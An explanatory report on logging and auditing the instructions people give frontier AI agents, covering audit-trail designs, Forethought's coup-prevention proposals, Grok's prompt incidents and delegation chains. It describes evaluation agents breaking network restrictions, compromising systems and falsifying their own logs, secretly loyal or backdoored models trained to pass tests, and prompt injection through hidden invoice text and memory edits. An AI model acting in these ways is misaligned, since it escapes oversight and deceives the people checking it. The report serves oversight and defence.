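# Logging and auditing the instructions given to frontier AI systems

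## What is an instruction log, and what is it for?

An instruction log is a record of the instructions that people give to an AI system. Each entry holds the instruction, the name of the person who gave it, their authority to give it, the time, and the model that received it. This report covers frontier AI systems, which are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models now work as agents that run software, send messages and delete files with little supervision, so an instruction can take effect well before anyone has looked at the result. A log lets someone other than the person who gave the instructions check them.

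### Who gives the instructions

The people and bodies whose instructions a system should follow are its principals. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, names three kinds: itself, the "operators" who build products on its models, and the end users. OpenAI (2025) ranks them in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of companies that build on its models, then users' requests, and where two conflict the model should follow the higher. Text that the model meets along the way, such as the output of a program, has no authority of its own. OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this order fundamentally unchanged. (OpenAI calls its business customers "developers". Here the developer is the firm that trains the model,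 and its business customers are deploying companies.)

Neither list has a separate category for governments. A ministry that buys access to a model is an ordinary customer. But a state can also press the developer, by contract or by law, and its instructions then reach the model as if they were the developer's own.

Most instructions are single requests, such as a user asking for a letter to be translated. A standing instruction, usually called a system prompt, is text that shapes every conversation a system has. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes a line from the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 that tells the model to stop using bullet points and headers if a user asks. Much of this material is equally mundane, but each line applies to everyone who uses the product, and the company can change it quickly. Anthropic shares its system prompts, while other companies keep theirs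 private. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know such prompts exist.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as an instruction that keeps running. It starts on a schedule or a trigger, reads new information and acts, perhaps long after the person who set it up has moved on. Because the agent stores the instruction but not its purpose, they propose a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, but they treat the figure as rough, and a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

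The orders that affect the most people may never appear in a conversation. When someone at the developer starts a training run, loosens a safety filter or replaces one version of the model with another, everyone who uses the system afterwards gets the altered one, but a log of chats alone would not record the change. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record that would. It has entries for technical events, such as the start of a training run or a change of settings, and for human decisions (approvals, and waivers that let a team depart from a normal control), each with its owner and reason.

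### The error that obedience leaves in place

Some failures originate in the model. It may misunderstand the task, as in OpenAI's example of a model that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." It may also understand the task but make a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Better training should reduce both kinds of failure. OpenAI lists harmful instructions separately, and still does in the 2026 version, which rearranges the rest of the list. Better instruction-following makes the harm from these instructions worse, because the system carries them out more quickly and thoroughly. The instruction may be an honest mistake or an abuse. Abuses range from a manager having an agent search a colleague's mail to a leader using AI to seize power.

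Models refuse some harmful orders. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a request for help making a bomb runs into a hard boundary that no user or deploying company can lift. But hard boundaries suit flagrant cases. Many harmful orders look like ordinary office work within a single conversation, and the model may have no way to see what makes them harmful, such as the person's lack of permission.

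OpenAI also doesn't want the model to settle such doubts on its own. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover, while the model remains faithful to human intent and oversight. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point out that a user will probably regret an angry email, but expecting the user to have second thoughts does not entitle it to act as if they already had.

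One could instead ask for a model with enough conscience to refuse, but some people see a danger in that. In a discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's published account of the character it wants its model to have, a commenter on the forum LessWrong reports that a number of acquaintances prefer OpenAI's strategy, summarized as "just make the models obey orders". They worry that a model with long-term goals of its own might conclude that it has to subvert human control for the greater good. The commenter suspects that obedient models will also end up with long-term goals, supplied by the system prompt. If so, an outsider would have to read a record of standing instructions to learn what an obedient system is working towards. Relying on obedience for safety also makes it more important that somebody checks the person who gives the orders.

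### Three jobs

A log may deter people from giving bad instructions even before anyone reads it, because they know their instructions are recorded. This depends above all on coverage. If staff know of one unrecorded route to the model, the log will not deter anyone willing to use that route. People also have to believe that someone will read the entries and that there will be consequences.

Detection means noticing misuse while someone can still stop it, so it has to be fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a case where it was slow. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers had full access to the evidence and saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but they did not understand its wider significance until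 an audit about two months later, in July.

Software can check an agent's actions very quickly, but people are slow to review the ones it flags. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on Aegis, a program that checks each of an agent's actions against a set of rules before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless actions. Because the 48 attacks were hand-picked, they are weak evidence that Aegis would stop an insider who has a valid login and gives plausible orders. At the same false alarm rate, a company whose agents take a million actions a day would have about 12,000 false alarms a day for people to sort through.

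The last job is reconstruction, which means working out what happened so that someone can fix it. This requires logs that are detailed and retained. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. Months after the launch, a customer complains that it recommended an unsuitable product. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was live in that channel on that day, which prompts and settings were active, who approved the release and whether anyone made emergency changes. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many companies these facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. The bank needs them partly to assign blame, but also to identify the bad change so it can reverse it.

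A log can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. If the bank deletes its entries after 30 days, it may still catch a rogue employee within the hour, but it will have no records left to answer the mortgage customer. If it keeps every entry but nobody reads them until there is a lawsuit, it can answer the customer but won't catch the employee in time.

### What people asked, and what the model did

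An instruction log records what people asked a model to do. The model's subsequent actions, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages, belong in an action log, and both logs are necessary for accountability.

Suppose an employee of an insurance company tells an agent to delete "old" customer records, and by the next morning the agent has deleted 40,000, some of them only two years old. The action log records the deletions but not the reason for them. The instruction log contains what looks like a routine request. Reading both logs alongside the company's standing instruction, which defines "old" as more than seven years, shows that the agent erred. If the employee had typed "older than two years", the same deletions would be the employee's error. If nobody had defined "old", both would be at fault, the employee for giving a vague order and the agent for not asking before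 it did something hard to undo.

An instruction log is not a safe basis for inferring what an AI system did. When OpenAI tested how consistently its models followed the Model Spec, the rates ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, with the later GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87. These figures are only a loose guide, because newer models have since replaced those tested and the test covers tone and personality as well as obedience. Even so, they show a substantial gap between what the rules require and what models do. The gap was widest in the incident at OpenAI, where no human directed the agents' individual steps, so a log of human instructions alone would have missed the break-in. The agents also falsified their own activity logs, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want the monitoring system, never the agent, to write the record.

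Nian and colleagues set out formally what the combined record has to support. A defensible audit of an agent ends in a verdict

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action in question, c the context in which it occurred, ν whether it complied with a stated rule, r the person or component responsible, and σ the guarantee that protects the record from alteration. Each slot can fail while the others hold. A log may show that an agent queried a database but leave out the query, in which case the action is on record and nobody can reconstruct it. Responsibility gets lost when one agent passes a task to a second, which uses a plug-in, which calls an outside service: the log has the last call and no trace of who started it all.

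An auditor can check compliance with a rule only if the log records the facts the rule depends on. Suppose the insurance company requires a manager's approval for mass deletions, but its log has no field for approvals. An auditor then can't tell from the log whether the employee followed the rule, however many deletions the company logs. Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, but it means that somebody has to choose the fields with the rules in mind, before anything goes wrong.

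### From a log to a check

Logging means recording events as they happen. Monitoring means searching those events for signs of trouble. It can run live and block an action, or it can run offline, where a reviewer, usually another AI model, reads stored transcripts afterward. An audit is a systematic check of records and practices against a stated standard, by an internal team or by outsiders. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, compares logs to aircraft black boxes. It also cautions that software that automatically collects evidence and fills in reports only provides input to an audit, which itself needs a defined scope, authority, independence and a process for remedying what it finds.

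For a log to restrain anybody, five things have to hold in turn.

1. Capture: the instruction has to enter the record. An order that goes to an unlogged copy of the model leaves nothing to check.
2. Integrity: a later change to an entry has to show. Engineers call a record with this property tamper-evident.
3. Custody: somebody has to hold the record and keep it available, preferably somebody other than the person whose orders are in it.
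4. Reading: a person or a program that can recognise trouble has to look, and look in time.
5. Power to act: whoever finds the trouble has to be able to stop it, reverse it or impose a consequence.

If any link fails, the whole chain fails. If each of the five links held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chain would hold about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that failures are accidental. Someone who means to abuse a model will look for the weakest link, and a principal who controls the log can weaken one deliberately.

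Writers disagree about how much of this chain the word "accountability" covers. Nian and colleagues require only that an auditor can determine from the record whether the system complied and who was responsible. Ojewale and colleagues also require that someone can question the people involved, and that consequences are possible. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a record alone provides answerability, meaning that a person has to explain a decision, and that accountability begins only where the explanation can lead to correction or sanction. The stricter usage is better when the principal is powerful, because a flawless log of a chief executive's orders changes little if its only reader has no power to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want somebody in place who can notice when things go badly wrong, contest the decision, halt the system and undo its effects, and who would face consequences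 for failing to act. As far as they could see in October 2026, no leading AI company had yet described anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

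## Why put the people in charge of an AI project on record?

A chief executive who wants something improper done has usually had to ask somebody to do it. That person might refuse, talk to a journalist, or give evidence years later. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think AI could remove this check. Their report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI. The report describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country, and it proposes logging what people inside an AI project ask the models to do.

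### How the witnesses disappear

Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the ministries, and any of these people can refuse. In an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that a leader who needs many helpers also needs a cause they can believe in, which makes it hard to grab power brazenly.

AI could replace the helpers, who at an AI company are researchers and engineers. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, a few executives might direct all of it with no other humans involved. The replacements would not have to be blindly obedient, and Forethought expects public pressure for systems that obey the law. But it also describes how a company could end up, without anyone plotting it, with a workforce that will carry out unethical but legal orders. The company trains an AI system to replace senior engineers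 and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management argues successfully that these would hurt productivity.

One such order might be to give the next model a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve whoever uses it while working for someone else. Building such a model may not be illegal. An April 2025 paper said it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing, because it would take so much technical work. An executive whose AI systems do that work no longer faces this obstacle, and may need to give the order only once. The first disloyal model can help build its successors and pass the loyalty on to them, until one of them is used in a ministry or a weapons system.

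If an executive has a secret loyalty planted in a model, tests of the finished model may miss it. Whoever planted it can train the model to pass the tests, and outside auditors may have weaker AI tools than the company they are checking. But the executive had to ask for the loyalty, and a log can preserve that request even if the executive made it only to an AI system.

A log can't fully replace a human witness, though. An employee can refuse an order and remember what people said in person. He may also come forward unprompted, whereas a log helps only if someone reads it. Forethought therefore pairs logging with legal protection for human whistleblowers and with models that refuse to help with coups.

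### What to log, and who should read it

Forethought's basic proposal is that AI projects log internal use of their models, meaning use by their own staff, contractors and automated agents, and review it for attempts to get round security or insert secret loyalties. Anthropic now plans similar central records. Reviewers should look for patterns over many sessions. They also need to know each user's role and duties, because a request for thousands of examples of a model lying convincingly is normal from a deception researcher but odd from someone in sales.

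Guardrail-free models, which lack the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, need more care. The log may be the only check on how they are used, so staff should have to reach them through an interface that logs. Anyone who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it outside that interface. Anyone who can fine-tune an ordinary model, which means training it a little further, may be able to remove its guardrails. Forethought suggests that companies could log all fine-tuning or automatically test models afterwards, though people might game the tests. It also wants guardrail-free models to be secure even against senior executives. Some readers of Forethought's report asked why a company should make such models at all. Forethought is sympathetic to this objection and suggests that a company could make one for a particular safety test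 and delete it afterwards.

Some AI research is dual-use: the same work could serve safety or a plot. For example, a researcher might build a model with a hidden loyalty to practise finding it. Forethought suggests that models could help with such work by default, while the company logs it and someone later checks it against the researcher's official duties. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need deeper review and approval from more people, because they are more likely to produce a loyalty that nobody else can detect.

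Hacking raises a similar problem, since a defender who finds a flaw in a bank's software has learned what a thief would want to know. The paper recommends that several people, with AI assistance, review early defensive use, partly so that no one is the only person who knows about an important flaw. A model that is good at hacking could also attack the logging system. The paper calls for strong arguments that such an attack would fail, and suggests live monitoring while a company first evaluates a new model, so that staff would see an attack on the monitor before it succeeded.

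A developer may also keep a capability, such as superhuman political strategy, to itself. Forethought would prefer the developer to share it with its board, many of its employees, auditors, and politicians from more than one party. If it doesn't, several trusted parties should at least receive the logs and transcripts of how others use the capability.

The authors also want AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Davidson describes systems that follow the law and company rules, and report suspicious activity to various powerful people. Such reporting comes closest to replacing the employee who leaks, because nobody has to decide to open the log. But a model that misreads a security exercise will accuse an innocent person, and one without guardrails may not report anything.

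### Why review some requests later instead of refusing them?

A refusal prevents harm, but like OpenAI's hard boundaries, it suits only flagrant cases. Someone who asks for help training a model without guardrails may plan to misuse it, or may be measuring how dangerous it would be if others misused it. The two requests can be identical, so telling them apart requires knowing who is asking, what their job is, and what they have asked for before.

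Suppose a company's researchers make 1,000 such requests a week and one is illegitimate. A model that refuses them all blocks that one, but also 999 legitimate requests, many of them for safety research. If each logged request takes ten minutes to review, about four full-time staff can check them all. They will miss some illegitimate requests, but the legitimate research can continue. Overcautious rules also reduce productivity, which Forethought points out makes them easier for a power-seeking leader to remove.

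How fast a review has to be depends on how soon the harm could occur. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and a secret loyalty does little damage until someone uses the model, so there is time to read the log. A cyberattack on a power grid could be over in minutes, so a refusal or a live block is far better. Another proposed option, for dual-use research, is for the model to help only after several people have signed off. This is slower for the researcher, but it brings back human witnesses.

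On AXRP, Filan objected to law-abiding AI on the grounds that countries can be too stable. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and if all of a state's AI systems refuse whatever the law forbids, they may block healthy changes as well as coups. Davidson conceded that even a nuanced version of the rule might lock in too much. He added that a country that automates its government and army will build in some answer to such crises, whether or not anyone has thought about it. Neither man was discussing logs, but the worry favours review over automatic refusal wherever there is time for it, because people can then judge the instruction in its circumstances. Review does not help with armed robots, because it would come too late to prevent a shooting.

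### An executive asks for changes to the next model

An executive who wants his company's next model to favour him could spread his requests to an internal research agent over six weeks. In the first week he asks for a summary of the tests that the safety team uses to find hidden loyalties. In the third week he has the agent write 5,000 training examples in which a model defers to his office during an emergency, saying he is preparing a continuity plan. A week later he asks it to train a small model that hides this behaviour until it receives a certain phrase, describing this as an exercise for the auditors. In the sixth week he tells it to add "the approved continuity data" to the training data for the next model.

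If people had done this work, the plan would have passed through a data engineer, someone on the safety team and whoever runs the training. One of them might have asked who approved the data. The agent may not ask, because each request comes with a plausible explanation.

A reviewer with the log can see the four requests together. She looks up the executive's duties and finds that they do not include writing training data. The auditors tell her they never ordered an exercise, and she finds no approval for the continuity data. These findings are enough to justify holding the release and searching the training data, though they do not prove a plot.

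If the executive runs the training team, writing training data is his job, so checking his actions against his duties reveals much less. For a chief executive, the check may reveal almost nothing, because nearly everything in the company falls within his duties. The check is therefore strongest against people in the middle of an organisation and weakest against those at the top, where Forethought sees the greatest danger. A company can partly compensate by requiring a second person to approve every change to the training data, whatever the rank of the person who wants it. The reviewer can then look for missing approvals, which are suspicious at any rank. Forethought also suggests dividing the work so that no single team influences every stage of training. Davidson told AXRP that the ideal conspiracy would join the people who shape a model's final behaviour with the people who test it.

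### Does the argument need superhuman AI?

In its work on AI-enabled coups, Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and says that all its risk factors depend on systems far beyond those of 2025. Even if such systems existed, the risk would be hard to estimate. On AXRP, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up".

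Losing a witness takes much less, because it happens whenever an agent does a job that would otherwise have gone through a colleague. A manager who wanted to read a subordinate's mail used to need an IT administrator's help. He can now ask an agent with the right permissions, and nobody else knows. Davidson gives a present-day example involving standing instructions on AXRP, where he accuses Elon Musk of altering the prompts of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to promote political views Musk likes. One person can change a system prompt in a few minutes, without the cooperation a newspaper owner would need from editors to slant the paper.

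Exclusive access has also become less hypothetical. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to its own staff and selected outside organisations because the model was so good at hacking. The precaution was sensible, and this is also the kind of case where Forethought's researchers would want outsiders to see how the people with access use the model.

Filan suggested on AXRP that employees who move between AI companies would spread the word about anything sinister. Davidson thought the protection came from having human staff at all, because asking them to keep quiet about a coup would backfire whether or not any of them changed jobs. That seems right, but this protection covers only the projects that people work on. A company can have thousands of employees and no witness to what one executive did with a team of agents. It is better to start logging while there are still plenty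 of colleagues to notice, and complain, when somebody's requests are missing from the record.

### Would a log deter someone who expects to win?

The threat of punishment deters people who think they might fail. After a successful coup, no prosecutor will use the log against the winner. A log can deter someone confident of success only by making success less likely, so someone has to read it, find the plot and act before the coup succeeds.

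Suppose an executive will go ahead with a plot only if his odds are better than even, and he puts his chance of success at 90 per cent when nobody is watching. If reviewers stop a share d of such plots in time, his chance falls to 0.9 × (1 − d). This is below one half once d is above about 44 per cent, so even review that misses half of such plots might deter him. Deterring someone who would accept worse odds would take a higher d. But if the company reads its logs only once a year, after the new model is already in use, d is close to zero and the logs won't deter him.

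Forethought also hopes that many potential plotters are opportunists, although it concedes that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. It imagines a leader with no plan who asks a superintelligent model without guardrails how best to achieve his goals. The model replies that seizing power would work best and drafts a plan that lets him deny serious wrongdoing. Forethought uses the story to argue for restricting access to such models. The story also supports logging, since a leader who knew that colleagues would read the conversation might never start it. No one knows how many leaders are like this.

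A plotter also has to worry about old records. Davidson told AXRP that someone might invent a better test five years after a company trained a secretly loyal model, and that this would expose the plot if the weights were still in storage. The plotter would also have to wonder whether he could delete all the records of the training data. Davidson suggests that companies deposit a copy of each model's weights in a secure place outside their control, so that they cannot quietly destroy the evidence. Filan pointed out that whoever holds the copy would also need to know that it matches the model in use.

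Logging is mainly a defence against secret plots and does little against a head of state who acts in the open. Davidson made this contrast on AXRP, saying that such a leader claims legitimate authority at every step, for instance as commander-in-chief of an army of robots, and so has nothing to hide. Forethought relies on other rules to prevent open coups, above all that no one person should command enough military AI to stage one.

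On the AXRP podcast, Filan suggested that fear might deter an executive from using a secretly loyal model, which would make logging less urgent. An executive who builds such a model has shown that models can hide their loyalties, so he should fear that this one is hiding goals of its own. Even a one-in-twenty chance of that should scare someone with a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because the executive could train the model to beat outsiders' tests while keeping better tests for himself that the model had never practised on. He did grant that the executive would have to deploy the model faster than he otherwise would, and that this would make anyone already worried about misaligned AI hesitate. Davidson's argument is stronger as long as companies release models despite such worries, because the executive is then taking a risk not much larger than the one his company had already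 accepted.

### Whose side is the reader on?

Some readers of the report worried that a leader who believes in the danger may put his own allies in charge of supervising AI companies and then use the log to watch his opponents. The best answer in Forethought's proposals is to have many people who do not trust one another read the log, including legislators from all the major parties. But more people could then leak a company's secrets, so Forethought proposes showing outsiders redacted versions of some material and having independent auditors confirm that the redactions are appropriate.

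The same question arises when AI systems read the logs, as they will have to at any large company. A secretly loyal model could ignore requests from the person it serves. Davidson proposed on AXRP that two companies build their models separately and use them to check each other for secret loyalties. A loyalty planted in one model would then give no reason to expect the same loyalty in the other. This requires at least two companies of similar ability, and Forethought gives the loss of such cross-checks as one reason not to merge all frontier AI work into a single national project.

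Another reader of the report was as worried about hackers as about leaders. An intruder impersonating a trusted staff member could give the same orders as a treacherous executive, and the log would record those orders completely and accurately but attribute them to an innocent person.

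## How can an entry show who gave an instruction?

The name in a log entry usually comes from a login, so it identifies the account but not necessarily the person using it. A company can make the name more reliable, for instance by requiring staff to touch a physical security key when they log in and again before any order with serious consequences. This stops most intruders who have only a stolen password, but not a colleague who borrows an unlocked laptop. An employee who regrets an order can therefore always claim that a colleague gave it.

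So an entry needs more than a name. Each field in the table settles one question about an instruction and leaves another open.

| Field | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated person | Whose login gave the order | Whether that person was at the keyboard |
| Role at the time | Whether the order fell within the person's duties | Whether those duties were too broad |
| Time | What came before and after the order | Whether the clock was right |
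| Exact text | What the person asked for | What the person meant |
| Standing instructions in force | What else shaped the model's response | Who wrote them, unless they have entries of their own |
| Model version | Which system received the order | Whether the label matches the weights |
| Permissions | What the agent was able to do | Whether the person wanted it to do all that |
| Approvals | Who else agreed, and to what | Whether the approver read the request |
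| Resulting actions | What the agent did next | Whether the order caused it |

Nian and colleagues cite research that traces the harm agents do to the gap between the authority an action uses and the authority the user granted. When an entry's permissions field is recorded alongside the request, a reviewer can see that gap, even where the model could not detect it.

Approvals are easy to record badly. In an example from the same paper, an agent looks up customer records and then sends an email, and the log shows both steps. The log omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, that the agent reworded it, and that a human approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent passed the check the first time or got past a rule by rewording its draft. An empty approval field is also ambiguous, because it could mean that nobody approved the action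 or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that software may have to mark explicitly where each phase of a task begins and ends. They count this as an unsolved measurement problem.

### A working example

Ojewale and colleagues built a small version of their proposed audit trail as an open-source Python library. Small pieces of code, which they call emitters, write an entry whenever something happens in the tools a company already uses to train and run models. A store keeps the entries in order and links each one to the previous one by a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. An auditor can then check that the sequence is intact and filter it, for example to list every change to one chatbot in March.

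Every entry has the same core fields, including an identifier, the time, the system, the "actor" and the model. Risk or compliance staff can type approvals and waivers into the same file, or vouch for facts such as a data licence. The software prompts them to enter what each decision applies to and any conditions. In the wider design, a company in a high-risk field could require an approval to appear in the log before any deployment.

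Adding all this to existing software takes little code, as intended. Ojewale and colleagues leave to future research how auditors would use such a record and whether it changes anyone's behaviour. Their sample entry, which records the registration of a public dataset, suggests where it could go wrong. It gives "Data Eng" as the actor and "latest" as the version. The actor is a team, so the entry doesn't identify a person, and "latest" will refer to different data as soon as somebody updates the dataset. The sample is only an illustration, but a busy engineer would probably fill in the fields in a similar way.

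The part of the library that handles live requests stores a hash of each request and can also store a short preview of the text. If somebody later produces the text of an instruction, the company can check it against the hash. Nobody can read the instruction from the hash, though, so this record has to point to a fuller one that fewer people may open.

### What shared accounts lose

Suppose the executive who spread four suspicious requests over six weeks had used a login shared by twelve people in a data team. The log would contain his requests among thousands from the team. The reviewer could not compare them with anyone's duties, because thirteen people with different jobs used the account. Even if she found the four requests, each of the thirteen could blame the others. Work rosters and network addresses might shorten the list of suspects, but the executive would have known from the start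 that the log could not identify him, so it would not have deterred him.

Some shared logins are deliberate. Scheduled agents commonly run under a service account, a login that belongs to a program, so the log entry for each instruction they carry out shows the program's name. The company can fix this by making each entry also name the person who set up the job.

Instructions are harder to trace to a person when an agent serves several people. Nian and colleagues cite a 2026 study of agents that keep one memory for several users, in which material meant for one user carried over to another without any attack. An instruction that one employee gives on Monday could therefore affect what the agent does for a colleague on Tuesday, and Tuesday's entry would name only the colleague.

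### Who changed Grok's prompt?

Recording the author matters even more for a standing instruction than for a single request. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about baseball and other unrelated subjects. In a post on X the next day, xAI said that someone had changed the Grok bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change violated its policies and circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

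xAI evidently had a record good enough to put a time on the change. Its statement did not say whose account made the change, what that person's job was or how they got past the review, and it did not quote the line they added. The company had been similarly vague three months earlier, when users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, blamed an employee whom he described only as having come from OpenAI and not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

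A company can have good reasons not to name a junior employee in public, but it could give a private record to an independent party. An authenticated entry could help confirm or refute claims such as Davidson's accusation that Musk altered Grok's prompts, which xAI's statement neither confirms nor refutes.

xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and invited the public to comment on every change. Outsiders could now read the wording, see when it changed and compare versions. They could not see who had asked for a change, since the employee who uploads a file need not be the one who wanted it. They also had to trust that the published text was the text in use, and that no other software added to it.

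That last assumption failed within two months. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Reporters found a recent line in the published files telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and they could see when xAI removed it. But a few days later, xAI blamed a change to other code, which it said had added a set of old instructions to the prompt for about 16 hours, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Readers of a published prompt cannot see what other code will add to it. xAI still kept publishing its prompts. Later that month, it found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, so it changed the prompts and put the details on GitHub.

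### Following an order through four agents

With Grok, one person edited one text. An order to an agent may pass through several others before anything happens. Suppose that a claims manager at an insurance company gives an agent a task, that this agent coordinates three more, and that one of them ends up paying $9,000 to a roofing firm. A log of the instructions could look like this:

| Entry | Parent | From | To | Instruction |
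|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Claims manager | Coordinating agent | Settle storm claims under $5,000 that are over 30 days old |
| 2 | 1 | Coordinating agent | Search agent | List storm claims over 30 days old |
| 3 | 1 | Coordinating agent | Policy agent | Confirm that each listed claim has cover |
| 4 | 1 | Coordinating agent | Payment agent | Pay the confirmed claims |
| 5 | 4 | Payment agent | Bank system | Pay $9,000 to the roofing firm |

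The parent column holds the number of the entry that led to each instruction. An investigator can trace the payment in entry 5 back to entry 4, and from there to the manager in entry 1. Because the log also contains the exact text at each step, she can see that the manager set a limit of $5,000 and that the coordinating agent left it out when it reworded the goal. With only the first and last entries, she would know that the manager had asked for claims to be settled and that $9,000 was paid, but not where the limit was lost.

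A faulty agent can cite the wrong parent number, so a signed authorisation is stronger evidence. When the manager gives the order, her login could issue a signed statement that the coordinating agent may pay storm claims of up to $5,000 each until Friday. The agent could pass on some or all of that authority but could not enlarge it. The bank system would check the statement before paying, so it would have refused the $9,000. Nian and colleagues discuss a proposal of this kind by South and others, and note that it covers only the moment of authorisation. The signature proves that the manager granted the authority, but the rest of the log has to show how the agents used it.

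Nian and colleagues also define how to measure whether a log preserves such chains. For each action they take the chain of those responsible, from whoever carried it out back to the person who started it. Here that is the payment agent, the coordinating agent and the manager, so the length is three. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain:

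AC = (actions with a fully recovered chain) / (all relevant actions)

A second measure, chain depth, is the average length of the chains recovered. If the agents make 100 payments, the log might keep the whole chain for 90 but only the payment agent for the other ten. Completeness is then 0.9, and the average depth is (90 × 3 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 2.8 out of a possible 3. Both figures are high, but the auditor still can't trace who ordered the roofing firm's payment if it is among the ten, and someone who wanted to hide a payment would try to put it there. A gap in the middle of a chain also cuts off everything above it, because the auditor works upwards from the action. She may have the manager's original order but be unable to connect it to the payment.

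### How close does existing software come?

Aegis, the program that checks an agent's actions before they run, records each action in full and signs the record. The record identifies the agent and the session, but not the whole chain of delegation above that agent. In the insurance example, it would reliably identify the payment agent but might omit the manager.

Instructions are hard to trace across agents built with different tools because these agents have no common format for recording who asked whom. Nian and colleagues list full attribution across such systems as an open problem. Speed is not an obstacle, since 99 per cent of checks in a run of 1,000 took no more than 23.1 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

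They also argue that most public agent software lacks the basic security that a trustworthy log depends on. For example, if agents don't have to prove their identity to one another, an entry recording that one instructed another is weak evidence that it did. A scan of six prominent open-source projects found 617 security problems, 269 of them rated critical. In 64 per cent of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

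The six projects probably have serious weaknesses, but the 617 findings are a poor guide to how many. The scanner looks for security flaws, which are only a rough stand-in for gaps in a log, and it placed just 134 of the findings in its highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 of them as likely false alarms.

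### Instructions that no person gave

The $9,000 payment could also have resulted from prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. Suppose the coordinating agent had passed on the limit correctly, but the roofing firm had uploaded an invoice with a line of hidden text saying that a supervisor had approved a higher amount. The search agent copies the line into its list, and the payment agent acts on it. Every parent number would still lead back to the manager, so an accurate log would point to the wrong person. To catch this, each entry has to list what the agent read as well as who instructed it.

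Planted text can also affect an agent after the task ends. The scan found an OpenClaw add-on containing an instruction for the agent to edit its own memory file, which influences how it behaves in later sessions. A malicious add-on could store an instruction there in the same way. The agent might follow that instruction weeks later, and the log would show no parent for it unless the log also covered changes to the memory file.

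Sometimes the instruction comes from an AI. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises findings from METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. They estimated that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. An agent that asks another for help is in effect giving an instruction that nobody at OpenAI wrote. Following the parent numbers would eventually lead to whoever launched the test, but that person had not ordered a break-in.

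When many agents influence one another, a single chain does not describe what happened. Nian and colleagues replace it with a network that links one agent to another wherever the first one's output affected what the second did. This describes events more accurately, but a network of 1,200 agents does not identify a person whom a board or court could question. To identify one, the log also has to show who chose to run the agents, with what permissions, and who was supposed to be monitoring them.

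### Recovering responsibility when the log is missing

Logs go missing for ordinary reasons, such as when an employee pastes an agent's report into an email or the work passes through three companies that each keep part of the record. Nian and colleagues tested a way to trace a passage to the agent that wrote it, using only the text. While each agent writes, software slightly shifts its choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor who holds the keys can later test which one fits each passage.

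In trials with four to six agents, the method assigned between 82 and 87 per cent of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the agents' passages well. In a harder test, the researchers removed every agent identifier, and the share of correct attributions was 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, compared with 0 to 4.2 per cent for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time, so the result is unimpressive if the score is a simple share of right answers. However, the other methods' very low scores suggest that the measure is stricter.

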